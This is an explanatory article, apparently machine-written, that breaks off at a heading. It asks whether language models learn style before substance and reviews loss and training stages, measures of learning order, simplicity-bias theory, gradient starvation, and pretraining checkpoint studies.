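# Do models learn style before substance during training and fine-tuning?

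## What style, substance and order mean in training

A large language model is a neural network that learns to write by predicting text. Its training data include spelling, grammar, page layout, facts about history, methods for solving equations, and opinions. Networks do not learn all of these at the same speed. One recurring suspicion is that they learn style (format, tone, diction and length) before substance (facts, skills, opinions and tendencies to act in certain ways), so that a model could sound like a physician well before it had learned much medicine. Testing this requires careful definitions, because "style", "substance" and "first" each have more than one meaning in the research.

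### Prediction, loss and the stages of training

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, based on the text so far. In Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), an example model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model writes by drawing one token from this distribution, adding it to the text and predicting again.

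The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the phrase continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Training averages these values over a batch of text and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average. The formula doesn't distinguish style from substance, so it treats a comma, a "furthermore" and the date of a treaty the same way. A model lowers its loss both by learning that formal prose avoids contractions and by learning who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, which is one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what next-word prediction can teach.

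To find out what a model learned first, researchers have to compare checkpoints, the copies of the network that developers save during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that a finished model is only a snapshot of a process, and that researchers should explain how a behaviour developed as well as describe it afterwards. They cite work by Kangaslahti and colleagues showing that total loss can fall smoothly even when particular skills improve in sudden jumps. The jumps were visible only after the researchers split the loss by type of example.

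Training usually runs in stages, each starting from the checkpoint the previous one produced. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. It has three main methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce example responses. Preference optimization makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, and the updates depend on the reward those outputs receive.

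The order of the methods varies. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists SFT, then a form of preference optimization called DPO, then RL. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a different order for the largest. Pretraining covered 15.1 trillion tokens and, according to the report, gave the model most of its knowledge and general language ability. Mid-training then added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Next, the team used RL to train five specialist versions of the model, merged them into one, and then applied SFT to the remaining gaps.

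The training stages also overlap. K2-Horizon's pretraining data already included text written like SFT examples, and its mid-training data included agent transcripts in the chat format. A base model like this has trained on assistant-style text long before post-training begins. Both teams released checkpoints from every stage (380 for K2-Horizon), so outsiders can study what each stage changed.

### One answer taken apart

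Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the unfinished phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of that model, replies "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006." It adds one sentence with the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

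The style of Tülu's answer is everything that could change without changing its claims. The answer is short and uses complete sentences and a neutral, encyclopedic tone. A note reading "Bush, in office 20 Jan 2001 to 20 Jan 2009" would give the same information in another style. The facts are the name and the dates. The answer also depends on skill, because the model has to treat an unfinished phrase as a question and, unless it recalls who was in office in 2006, work out that the year falls between 2001 and 2009.

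A stance is the position a model states on a question of opinion. This answer contains none because the prompt was not a question of opinion. If asked whether Bush was a good president, the model would either take a stance or decline to. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones unlike the training data, so no single answer can show one. To test whether Tülu is disposed to be accurate, a tester might insist that Al Gore was president in 2006, or ask about an official so obscure that the honest reply is "I don't know".

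Substance consists of facts, skills, stances and dispositions. Topic, here the American presidency, doesn't fit neatly under style or substance. Changing the topic changes the claims, but a model can stay on the topic of presidents and get every name wrong. Topic is best treated as a separate category. Zhang and Wu (2024) do this in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, where they rewrite documents to change only the style, only the topic or only the facts.

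Researchers who work on changing the style of text have never agreed on a definition of style. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, describe content as what a text conveys and style as how it conveys it, but they decline to define style further. Their example of a change of style turns "Please, let us know of your needs" into "What do you want?", and it is not clear that the second sentence still conveys a polite invitation. The survey *Text Style Transfer* (2020) notes that in practice the field treats whatever labels its datasets have as styles. Sentiment is a popular label, although the survey acknowledges that it is arguable whether sentiment is style. Turning praise of a restaurant into a complaint changes the claim, so if a change of style must leave claims unchanged, sentiment is closer to stance.

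A later survey, also called *Text Style Transfer* (2024), reports that some methods go further and assume each token carries either style or content, never both. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had rejected that kind of division in his essay *The Status of Style*, arguing that style is sometimes a matter of what a writer says, not only how they say it.

Technical terms support Goodman's point. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that terminology is part of both content and style. In one of their examples, a medical abstract calls a tumour "extramedullary", meaning that it lies outside the bone marrow. ChatGPT's casual rewrite has the cells "somewhere other than where they're supposed to be", which makes the tone friendlier but omits the detail about bone marrow. If training makes a model more likely to write "extramedullary" in the right place, the model may have learned how pathologists talk or where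 this tumour grows. The lower loss on that token could result from either.

The same difficulty arises with dispositions, such as refusal. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate preference data with a user who asks how to embezzle money. One candidate reply calls embezzling a felony and declines to help, while the other starts explaining fake expense reports. The first reply combines a manner, seen in its stern opening and stock formula, with the choice to refuse. A model can show either one without the other. It can warn that embezzling is a felony and then explain the expense reports anyway, or it can refuse cheerfully. Because the training example shows the manner and the choice together, it doesn't determine which of them the model will learn.

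A feature that looks like formatting can also be part of a model's skill. Lambert gives the example of long step-by-step reasoning. Base models that learn it through RL on mathematics problems then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, so removing it as mere style would probably remove some of the skill too.

### Four questions in one

The statement that models learn style first can answer four different questions, which people often run together. They concern order, share, source and masking.

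*Order* means which of two things the model acquires first, and it makes sense only for a given stretch of training. Over its whole history, Tülu learned the fact about Bush before the assistant's manner, since the base model already supplied the name. That does not refute the idea that style comes first, because that idea is about order within pretraining or within one round of fine-tuning.

*Share* is the fraction of the total change that each feature, such as style or facts, accounts for. Zhang and Wu fine-tuned models on biomedical abstracts and found that style and topic shifted quickly while facts came slowly. They also found that facts made up only a small part of the total change in probability. Neither finding implies the other. In an invented answer of 30 tokens, two of which carry facts, training might cut the loss by 3 on each fact token and by 0.5 on each of the other 28. Facts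 would then account for 6 of a total fall of 20, or 30 percent. Their share can be small because few tokens carry them, even if the model learned them before anything else.

*Source* means the stage of training that supplied a style, fact or ability. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while post-training selects a format and style. This is a claim about source, so it could be true whether a model learns style or facts first during pretraining. Source is also easy to misjudge, because a model may learn a behaviour in one stage and first show it in its answers in a later one.

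*Masking* is about whether style or substance can be present without the other. Fluent prose with no knowledge behind it is the familiar case. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, documents the reverse in six base models and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers worse at telling the two apart. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, this change came during SFT.

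A probe shows only that information can be extracted from a model, not that the model can use it. In the authorship task, even simple counts of words and phrases separated the texts. Laubrock's second task, which was to judge whether statements were true when some were negated, gives better evidence because the models that had failed to use the information did use it after post-training. Probes could extract the truth of the statements from every model almost perfectly, but several base models answered incorrectly until they were post-trained. Based on the answers alone, the ability would seem to have emerged in post-training, although the information was already present in the base model.

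The order in which a model learns style and substance is also independent of whether its style masks its substance. A model can learn style first and still learn the facts by the end of training, which leaves nothing to mask. Developers can train a model to withhold something it already knows, in which case it learned the substance before the surface behavior that hides it.

### Three measures of "first"

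There are several ways to decide what a model learned first, even within a single stretch of training with scores at every checkpoint. The simplest is to count something as learned at the first checkpoint where its score reaches a fixed level, such as 50 percent. Another is to use a set fraction of that score's own final value, such as 80 percent. A third is to compare each kind of token's share of the loss reduction so far. This share is the fall in that kind's summed loss since the start, divided by the fall in the loss of the whole text. The kind that supplies most of the early fall counts as first.

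These measures can give conflicting results for the same two learning curves. In the invented example below, each token carries either style or a fact, though real text does not divide so cleanly. The score is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and it is the same for all tokens of one kind.

| Checkpoint | Style tokens | Fact tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
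| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If the threshold for learning is a fixed score of 0.50, style comes first, reaching it at checkpoint 1 while facts reach it at checkpoint 3. If the threshold is 80 percent of each one's final score, facts come first. They reach their threshold of 0.40 at checkpoint 1, and style reaches its threshold of 0.72 at checkpoint 3.

When order is judged by which kind of token contributes more to the fall in loss, the result depends on the proportion of fact tokens in the text. Between checkpoints 0 and 1, the loss on each style token falls by ln(0.50/0.20), about 0.92, and the loss on each fact token by ln(0.40/0.01), about 3.69. If the text has 27 style tokens and 3 fact tokens, style contributes 69 percent of the total fall and so comes first. If it has 21 style tokens and 9 fact tokens, facts contribute 63 percent and come first, even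 though the learning curves are the same.

In real models too, whether different models appear to learn tasks in the same order can depend heavily on how "learned" is defined. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 small tasks, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital, through the pretraining of models from four families. They compared the models' learning orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With a fixed threshold of 50 percent accuracy, the correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.86. With a threshold of half of each model's own best score, it averaged 0.53. These correlations measure agreement between models, so the drop does not show that the order reversed within any one model.

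Liu and colleagues distrust the relative threshold because a weak model can reach half of its own best score early while still barely able to do the task. This is a good reason to be wary of relative thresholds when a model never masters a task. Fixed thresholds are also unreliable, especially for comparing style with substance, because a score of 50 percent for tone and a score of 50 percent for medical facts come from different tests, with different levels of difficulty and different scores for pure guessing. An easy test of tone can therefore make tone appear to come first. No common scale exists to correct for this, so a finding that style came first is more convincing when it holds under several thresholds and more than one measure.

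## What theory predicts about learning order

Most mathematical work on learning order concerns networks far simpler than language models, trained on tasks such as fitting a curve or telling aeroplanes from birds. These networks generally learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency that researchers call simplicity bias. If style is simpler than substance, this supports the idea that models learn style first, but each theory defines "simple" differently.

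### Slow waves before fast ones

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying (low-frequency) functions before rapidly varying ones. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* with a curve made by adding ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles between 0 and 1, the next completed 10, and so on up to 50. They trained a network with six layers of 256 units to fit the curve at 200 evenly spaced points. Every 100 steps, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained. The network learned the slow waves first and the fast ones last.

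In the first version of the experiment, all ten waves had the same height. In the second, the heights rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, and the network still learned the slow waves first. A wave's contribution to the squared error grows with the square of its height, so the slowest wave made up only about 0.3 percent of the total error at the start.

The same tendency appears in networks used for real tasks. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) trained image classifiers on labels with added wave-shaped noise. The networks fitted the lowest-frequency noise almost immediately but had still not fitted the highest-frequency noise after 250 passes through the data.

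### Why some errors shrink faster than others

The mechanism is easiest to derive for squared loss, which is half the sum of the squared differences between a network's outputs and their targets. Let f(x) be the output for input x, and let r be the list of errors, output minus target, on all the training examples. Gradient descent changes every parameter a little at each step, in proportion to a learning rate η. A change that corrects the output for one example usually alters the outputs for others too. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly two examples are linked in this way:

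K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output for x is to each parameter. If the outputs for two inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, K is large, and correcting one error also corrects the other. If K is zero, training on one example does not change the output for the other.

The kernel values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix K. In the limit of very small steps, the errors follow the equation

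dr/dt = −ηKr

This equation mixes the errors on different examples together. The way to untangle them is to look for patterns of error, spread across the examples, that K only stretches or shrinks. These are its eigenvectors, and the factor by which K multiplies each one is its eigenvalue, λ. If c is the amount of error along one eigenvector, then dc/dt = −ηλc, and the solution is

c(t) = c(0) exp(−ηλt)

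Each component of the error thus decays at its own rate, independently of the others. With η = 1, a component falls to 5 percent of its starting value after ln 20 / λ time units, or about 3/λ. That is about 3 time units for λ = 1 and about 300 for λ = 0.01. At time 3, the first component is almost gone, but 97 percent of the second remains. The starting size c(0) does not affect the rate, which fits Rahaman and colleagues' finding that making the fast waves taller did not move them earlier in the learning order.

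This equation implies spectral bias only if smooth functions have the large eigenvalues. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves this for two-layer networks with inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere. The paper also proves a version of the decay law for wide two-layer networks trained in discrete steps. After T steps, the error along the leading eigenvectors is at most a multiple of (1 − λ)^T plus a small remainder, where λ is the smallest of their eigenvalues. For small λ, (1 − λ)^T is close to exp(−λT).

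The derivation treats the kernel K as constant, which is a good approximation only for very wide networks. In ordinary training, K changes as the network learns, so its initial eigenvalues may not determine the whole learning order.

The order also depends on the data and the network's design. When Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs along a flower-shaped curve, spectral bias weakened as the number of petals grew. A signal that oscillates quickly along such a curve can be a fairly smooth function of position in the plane, and the network can learn that smoother function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the nonlinear rule that each unit applies to its input. For tables of data and for predicting numerical values, they found activation functions that let networks learn more complex functions and make better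 predictions than the standard choice, ReLU. For classifying images, ReLU was already close to the best. Simplicity bias therefore depends partly on engineering choices, and its strength in one kind of network is weak evidence about its strength in another.

### Deep networks learn in steps

Under exponential decay, all the components start improving at once and improve gradually, but adding a layer can make learning much more sequential. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix of weights and then by another, with no activation function in between. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but it would learn them differently.

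Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent modes. Each mode links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs, with a strength s. For suitable starting weights, the amount u of a mode that the network has learned follows the equation

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

with time in units set by the learning rate. The factor (s − u) slows learning as the network approaches the correct value. The factor u slows it at the beginning, because each layer gets a useful training signal only to the extent that the other layer already carries the mode. The result is an S-shaped curve: a long plateau, a rapid rise and a levelling off. The time needed is roughly inversely proportional to s, so stronger correlations come first.

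If two modes have strengths 1 and 0.5, and u starts at one millionth for both, the stronger mode is half learned after about 6.9 time units. By then the weaker mode has reached only 0.2 percent of its final value. If each mode's error had instead decayed exponentially, at rates of 1 and 0.5, the weaker mode would have been 29 percent learned when the stronger was half learned. In a deep network, a modest difference in strength can therefore look like two separate stages.

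Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network trained on the same task, though they warned that the resemblance probably depends on the problem. Their data described 32 items arranged in a tree, with items on nearby branches sharing more features. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same three researchers, uses deep linear networks to explain how concepts differentiate during development, with broad categories separating before narrow ones. Such a learner would tell animals from plants before it told birds from fish. Both distinctions are matters of substance, so the theory predicts that some facts are learned before others but doesn't address style.

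### From averages to interactions

Another approach studies which statistics of the data a network uses, rather than the function it learns. In a set of images, the simplest statistics are means, such as the average brightness of each pixel in pictures of aeroplanes. Covariances are the next simplest, and describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that classifiers use these statistics in that order, and named the tendency distributional simplicity bias.

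The analysis began with a single artificial neuron. Early in training, the neuron separated two classes by the difference between their means. It then took account of their covariances, and only later of higher-order statistics.

To test the idea on a deep network, Refinetti and colleagues made imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest imitation kept only the mean and covariance of each class, and its images looked like coloured noise. Two others, made by image-generating networks, kept progressively more of the higher-order statistics. The researchers trained identical networks on the real photographs and on each imitation, then tested them all on real photographs. The network trained on coloured noise matched the accuracy of the one trained on photographs for about the first 50 steps, and the networks trained on the two better imitations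 matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So the higher-order statistics made no measurable difference to accuracy in the first 50 steps.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones. When the test images had the right means and covariances for their class but were otherwise random, the loss first fell, then rose as the networks began to rely on details that the artificial images lacked. Belrose and colleagues also edited real images so that their simple statistics matched another class. In one version, they gave each pixel the range of values typical of the other class but left the object recognisable. Networks tended to assign these images to the other class between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, but not later in training.

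In the same paper, Belrose and colleagues extend the idea to text by representing each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. Averaging these lists over many texts gives the frequency of each token at each position, and averaging the product of two entries gives how often two tokens occur together. Means in an image dataset thus correspond to single-token frequencies in text, and second-order statistics correspond to pair frequencies. This is a theorem about how to describe text, and it does not prove that a language model learns single tokens before pairs. The evidence for that order comes from experiments, including the paper's tests on language models and other work on saved checkpoints.

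*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to longer combinations, using transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The researchers built transformers whose depth limited interactions in a prediction to at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens. They trained these on simple children's stories and used them to generate imitations. Then they trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories and measured its loss on the imitations during training.

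At first the loss fell together on all the imitations. It changed little on the 3-token version after 10,000 steps and levelled off on the 9-token version by 30,000, but was still falling on the 33-token version at 100,000. A small model trained on next-token prediction showed the same pattern, with the loss on low-order imitations levelling off within the first 500 steps. Rende and colleagues could not rule out that their method of generating the imitations left some unwanted correlations in them.

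One of the 3-token imitations begins "Once upon a time", introduces a boy named Timmy, and continues "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". It has the vocabulary and stock opening of a children's story, but it makes no sense. This is the closest result in this theoretical work to style before substance.

### Is style simple?

The resemblance is imperfect, because both style and substance can involve few or many interacting tokens. The phrase "George W. Bush" is a short pattern, and a model that has learned to follow "George W." with "Bush" has learned part of a fact. Some features of style depend on longer patterns. A rhyme scheme links words that may be dozens of tokens apart, and a model must also track distant tokens to keep a formal tone through a long letter or close a bracket opened three lines earlier. A model that learned short patterns before long ones would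 therefore learn some facts before some features of style.

Spectral bias is even harder to apply, and no theorem equates style with low frequency. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues distinguish two meanings of frequency in image classification: how much fine detail an image contains, and how quickly the network's output changes as the image changes. Spectral bias concerns the second, which for text corresponds to how much the prediction changes when the text changes slightly. Replacing a comma with a full stop changes whether the next word should be capitalized, so this formatting rule varies rapidly. The capital of France stays the same across many ways of asking for it, so in that respect the fact varies slowly, but replacing "France" with "Spain" changes the answer completely. Tokens also have no natural distance from one another, so it is unclear how to measure a small change.

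Language models also train on a different loss, cross-entropy (negative log-probability). The separation into components that each decay at their own rate was a result for squared loss. Under cross-entropy, the size of each update depends on the probabilities the model already assigns, so progress on one component can alter progress on another.

Style may also come first simply because it is more common in the training data. Nearly every document contains punctuation, function words and some recognisable register, whereas a given fact about a treaty or a tumour may appear in very few. Suppose that a network trained under squared loss learns two equally complex patterns with separate parameters, and that one occurs in every document and the other in one document out of a hundred. Averaging the loss over documents multiplies each pattern's rate of learning by the share of documents that contain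 it. If the rate for the common pattern is 1, the rate for the rare one is 0.01, and they again take about 3 and 300 time units to learn.

Cross-entropy can produce a similar gap. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, derived it for a small nonlinear network that sorts inputs into two classes. If the inputs are the same size and one class supplies 90 percent of the examples, the network reaches a given level of confidence on that class about nine times as fast as on the other, because it gets more updates for the common class. To get an exact solution, they assumed that every example in a class was identical, which is far from true of real data.

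Biderman and colleagues raise a more general form of this objection. They point out that spectral bias is a property of the learned function, while distributional simplicity bias is a property of the data, and neither is simply a generalisation of the other. They suggest that both may reflect a more basic bias towards whatever patterns are disproportionately common in the training data. The nature of the data, or how people collect it, would then explain why common patterns also tend to be simple.

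The sine-wave experiment is hard to explain this way. All ten waves were present across the same 200 points, and the network learned the slow waves first even in the version where the fast waves were taller. How common a pattern is therefore cannot fully explain learning order in every kind of network.

For text, however, the objection is strong, because a short pattern is always at least as common as any longer pattern that contains it. Every occurrence of "president of the United States", for example, is also an occurrence of "United States". Rende and colleagues' results therefore fit a preference for simple patterns and a preference for common ones equally well. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a fact is common and a style is rare. If repetition matters most, a model trained on news from 2006 should learn the name of the American president before it learns to write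 a sonnet. To separate the explanations, researchers must control how often and in what form each item appears in the training text, as they do in experiments that plant invented facts.

### How an early feature can slow a later one

Under cross-entropy, a feature learned early can also slow the learning of a later one. The gradient on the model's score for the correct answer has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose an easy feature alone raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 on some example. The gradient then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so any harder feature that predicts the same answer gets a training signal only one ninth as strong from that example.

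Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a case in which every example of a class contains one feature and only 10 percent also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. If training stops once the network is 99.99 percent confident on every example of the class, the network can be at most 72 percent confident on an input that contains only the rarer feature. If the rarer feature occurs in 1 percent of the examples, the limit is 52 percent, which is close to chance.

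They also tested the effect on photographs of cats and dogs, after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. The network classified the altered test photographs perfectly, but its accuracy on the original photographs was 43.2 percent, worse than guessing. The altered photographs still showed whiskers, ears and body shapes, but brightness had been enough to reduce the loss.

This effect depends on how well a feature separates the classes as well as how common it is. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this with two classes of points arranged in interlocking curves. When the classes overlapped slightly from left to right, the network used both horizontal and vertical position and learned a curved boundary. After a small shift made the classes separable by a straight line, the network relied on horizontal position alone, even with longer training. For very wide networks with two linked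 features, the paper proves that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the final response to the weaker one. Its remedy is to penalise large output scores instead of large weights, which led the network to learn the curved boundary even after the shift.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) proves a more extreme result for an artificial dataset where the label can be predicted from one coordinate with a simple linear rule, or from other coordinates with more complicated rules. A network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost entirely on the simple coordinate, and its weights on the others hardly move from their starting values.

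Gradient starvation requires that the easy feature and the hard one predict the same thing. In ordinary pretraining, style is often not enough to predict a fact. After "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a model might use grammar and register to predict that a president's name comes next. If that left twenty equally likely names, the correct one would have a probability of 0.05 and the gradient on its score would still be 0.95, so learning the style would barely have reduced the signal for learning the fact.

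Fine-tuning can create the opposite situation. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and every harmful request in the training data happens to contain the word "illegal", while no harmless one does. A model that learned only to react to that word could give the correct refusals a probability of 0.99. The remaining gradient would then be only 0.01, leaving little pressure to learn what makes a request harmful. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it would not be visible from the training loss alone.

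## What checkpoints saved during pretraining show

Studies that test language models at many checkpoints during pretraining largely agree that models learn common words and grammar early, and many facts and most reasoning later. These studies rarely test style itself, though, and how early a model seems to know a fact depends heavily on how the researchers ask for it.

### Single words, then longer sequences

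An n-gram is a sequence of n words. In "She poured a cup of coffee", the word "coffee" is a 1-gram, "of coffee" is a 2-gram, and "poured a cup of coffee" is a 5-gram. Counting n-grams is a crude way to predict text. Suppose "poured a cup of" occurs 200 times in a collection of documents, and "coffee" follows it 120 times. The 5-gram estimate for "coffee" is 120/200, or 0.6. The 1-gram estimate is the word's share of all the words in the collection, whatever came before it, so it is always higher for "the" than for "coffee".

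In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with n-gram estimates from the training data. Most checkpoints came from transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the rest came from small models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. For about 78,000 words in ordinary web sentences, they correlated the log-probability each checkpoint gave the word with the word's n-gram log-probability. In every model, the correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, then the correlation with word pairs, and so on towards five-word sequences. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in large models.

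Simplicity bias would lead us to expect this order, and three simple measures account for much of what the models did. Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. At the point in training when frequency mattered most, the three together explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. That figure then fell, but after the earliest steps it never dropped below half, even in the largest models. Similarity of meaning began to matter during the same early phase as frequency, so in a loose sense the models picked up the topic of a passage almost as soon as they picked up which words are common.

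However, short sequences can carry facts as well as style, so this order does not show that models learn style first. The test sentences also had no capitalised words after the first, which rules out nearly all names of people and places. The results are therefore far more about common vocabulary and phrasing than about facts.

### Grammar before facts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment, *Probing Across Time*, that directly compared how a model learns grammar and facts. They retrained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words rather than predicting the next one, and tested about 62 of its checkpoints. To measure grammar, they trained simple classifiers to identify parts of speech and sentence structure from the model's internal activity. They also checked whether the model scored "Rachelle had bought that chair" higher than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". To measure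 factual knowledge, they blanked out a word, as in "Humphrey Cobb was a ___ and novelist", and checked whether the model's top prediction was "screenwriter".

The classifiers made 97 percent of their total improvement within the first 20 percent of training. Choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences took somewhat longer, about 36 percent of training. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half. The model never learned many of the reasoning tasks. For example, it did no better than guessing when comparing the sizes of two objects.

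The researchers then repeated the pretraining separately on Wikipedia, news and stories. The models learned grammar before facts each time, but the source affected their learning of facts much more. The model trained on stories learned facts very slowly, probably because stories contain few of them. Progress also varied between tests of factual knowledge, with scores on one large set of questions levelling off quickly and scores on another rising slowly throughout.

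*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers much earlier stages of training. It uses roughly 30 short openings written for the study, each with a correct and an incorrect ending. It compares the probabilities of the two endings, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". In Pythia, a family of models trained on about 300 billion tokens, the preference for correct forms had begun to grow by the time the models had seen about 100 million tokens. It levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, by which time the correct form was roughly 30 times as probable as the incorrect one.

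The same researchers compared the internal vectors for these words at each checkpoint with the vectors at the end of training. The vectors did not start to settle until well after 1 billion tokens, and they levelled off only after 100 billion. The researchers conclude that models become competent with word forms before they become competent with meaning. The finding about word forms is persuasive for the examples they chose, but the conclusion about meaning is weaker. A word's vector can keep changing while the model uses the word correctly, and they did not test whether the models understood the words at each stage. The word-form results also had an exception. Every model preferred "my" to "mine" after "This book is", apparently because "is my" is much more common than "is mine".

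These results show that models learn a good deal of grammar early, but they don't show when models learn style, which is mostly a choice between grammatical sentences. A court judgment and a tabloid report of the same trial both use the plural after "these" but differ in tone, diction and length. A test of style would need to check something like whether a model continuing a doctor's notes is more likely to write "the patient denies chest pain" than "he says his chest is fine". Neither *Probing Across Time* nor the study of word forms includes such a test. A model may well learn the register of medical notes as early as it learns plurals, but a register also involves specialist terms and habits of phrasing that are much rarer than plurals.

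### A shared order across 91 tasks

Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of skills, using 91 small tasks. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that depend on them, even though nobody arranges the training data that way. They studied models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints of each.

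Models learned to copy strings first. Next came simple operations on letters, such as turning "b" into "B", and reading tasks, such as working out whom "she" refers to. Changing the form of a word, from "run" to "running", generally came before tasks that need stored knowledge, such as translating "hello" into French or naming a country's currency. Multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning came last. One group of early tasks is called "fact extraction", but these require the model to find a detail in a passage in the prompt, so they test reading rather than memory of facts about the world.

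With a fixed threshold of 80 percent accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81, and the lowest value for any pair was 0.64. That is strong agreement for models with different designs and training data. As with the 50 percent thresholds, agreement was weaker when the threshold was relative to each model's own best score, averaging 0.50 at 80 percent of that score. Part of the agreement at the fixed threshold is about which tasks were too hard to master, because all the tasks a model never mastered were tied for last.

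The prediction that combined skills emerge no earlier than their components held up less well. One combined task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both changing the word's form and capitalising it. The prediction held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19, the combined skill emerged before one of its components, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved giving the first letter of something. The researchers' example of the component task uses a whole phrase ("the cat went up the tree"), while their examples of the combined tasks use a single word, so the combined tasks may have been easier. If so, these reversals come from the choice of test items and are weak evidence about the underlying skills.

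The checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so this study cannot show what happens at the start of training. Pythia's preferences for correct word forms had already levelled off by the time a first checkpoint is typically saved. A model can also prefer "I am going" to "I am go" long before it can turn "run" into "running" on request after seeing a few examples. Similarly, it is presumably easier for a model to write in a formal tone when the surrounding text is formal than to make an informal letter formal when asked.

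### Difficulty can look like order

Unequal difficulty can also distort comparisons between kinds of knowledge. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem in *What Improves During Pretraining?*. For each of 16,239 multiple-choice questions, they measured how probable the question and its correct answer were for eight models, each trained on web text collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. The probabilities were similar across all eight models for some questions and varied a lot for others. The researchers then followed both groups of questions through the pretraining of six other models.

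Early in training, the models did about equally well on the two groups. By the end, accuracy on the variable questions was 7.3 points higher, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result is 100. Much of this gap seems to come from difficulty rather than from a kind of knowledge that models acquire late. The variable questions were slightly easier, in that the eight yearly models assigned their text a higher probability on average. Adjusting for this reduced the gap to 3.7 points, and two further adjustments for difficulty reduced it to 1.4. When the researchers measured variation in absolute terms instead of relative to the average, the questions classed as variable were harder and the gap reversed.

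Some of the effect seems real. After the first adjustment, a gap of 6.9 points remained on the science and general-knowledge questions, but the gap nearly disappeared on the questions about everyday situations. The comparison between grammar and facts in RoBERTa includes no such adjustment.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

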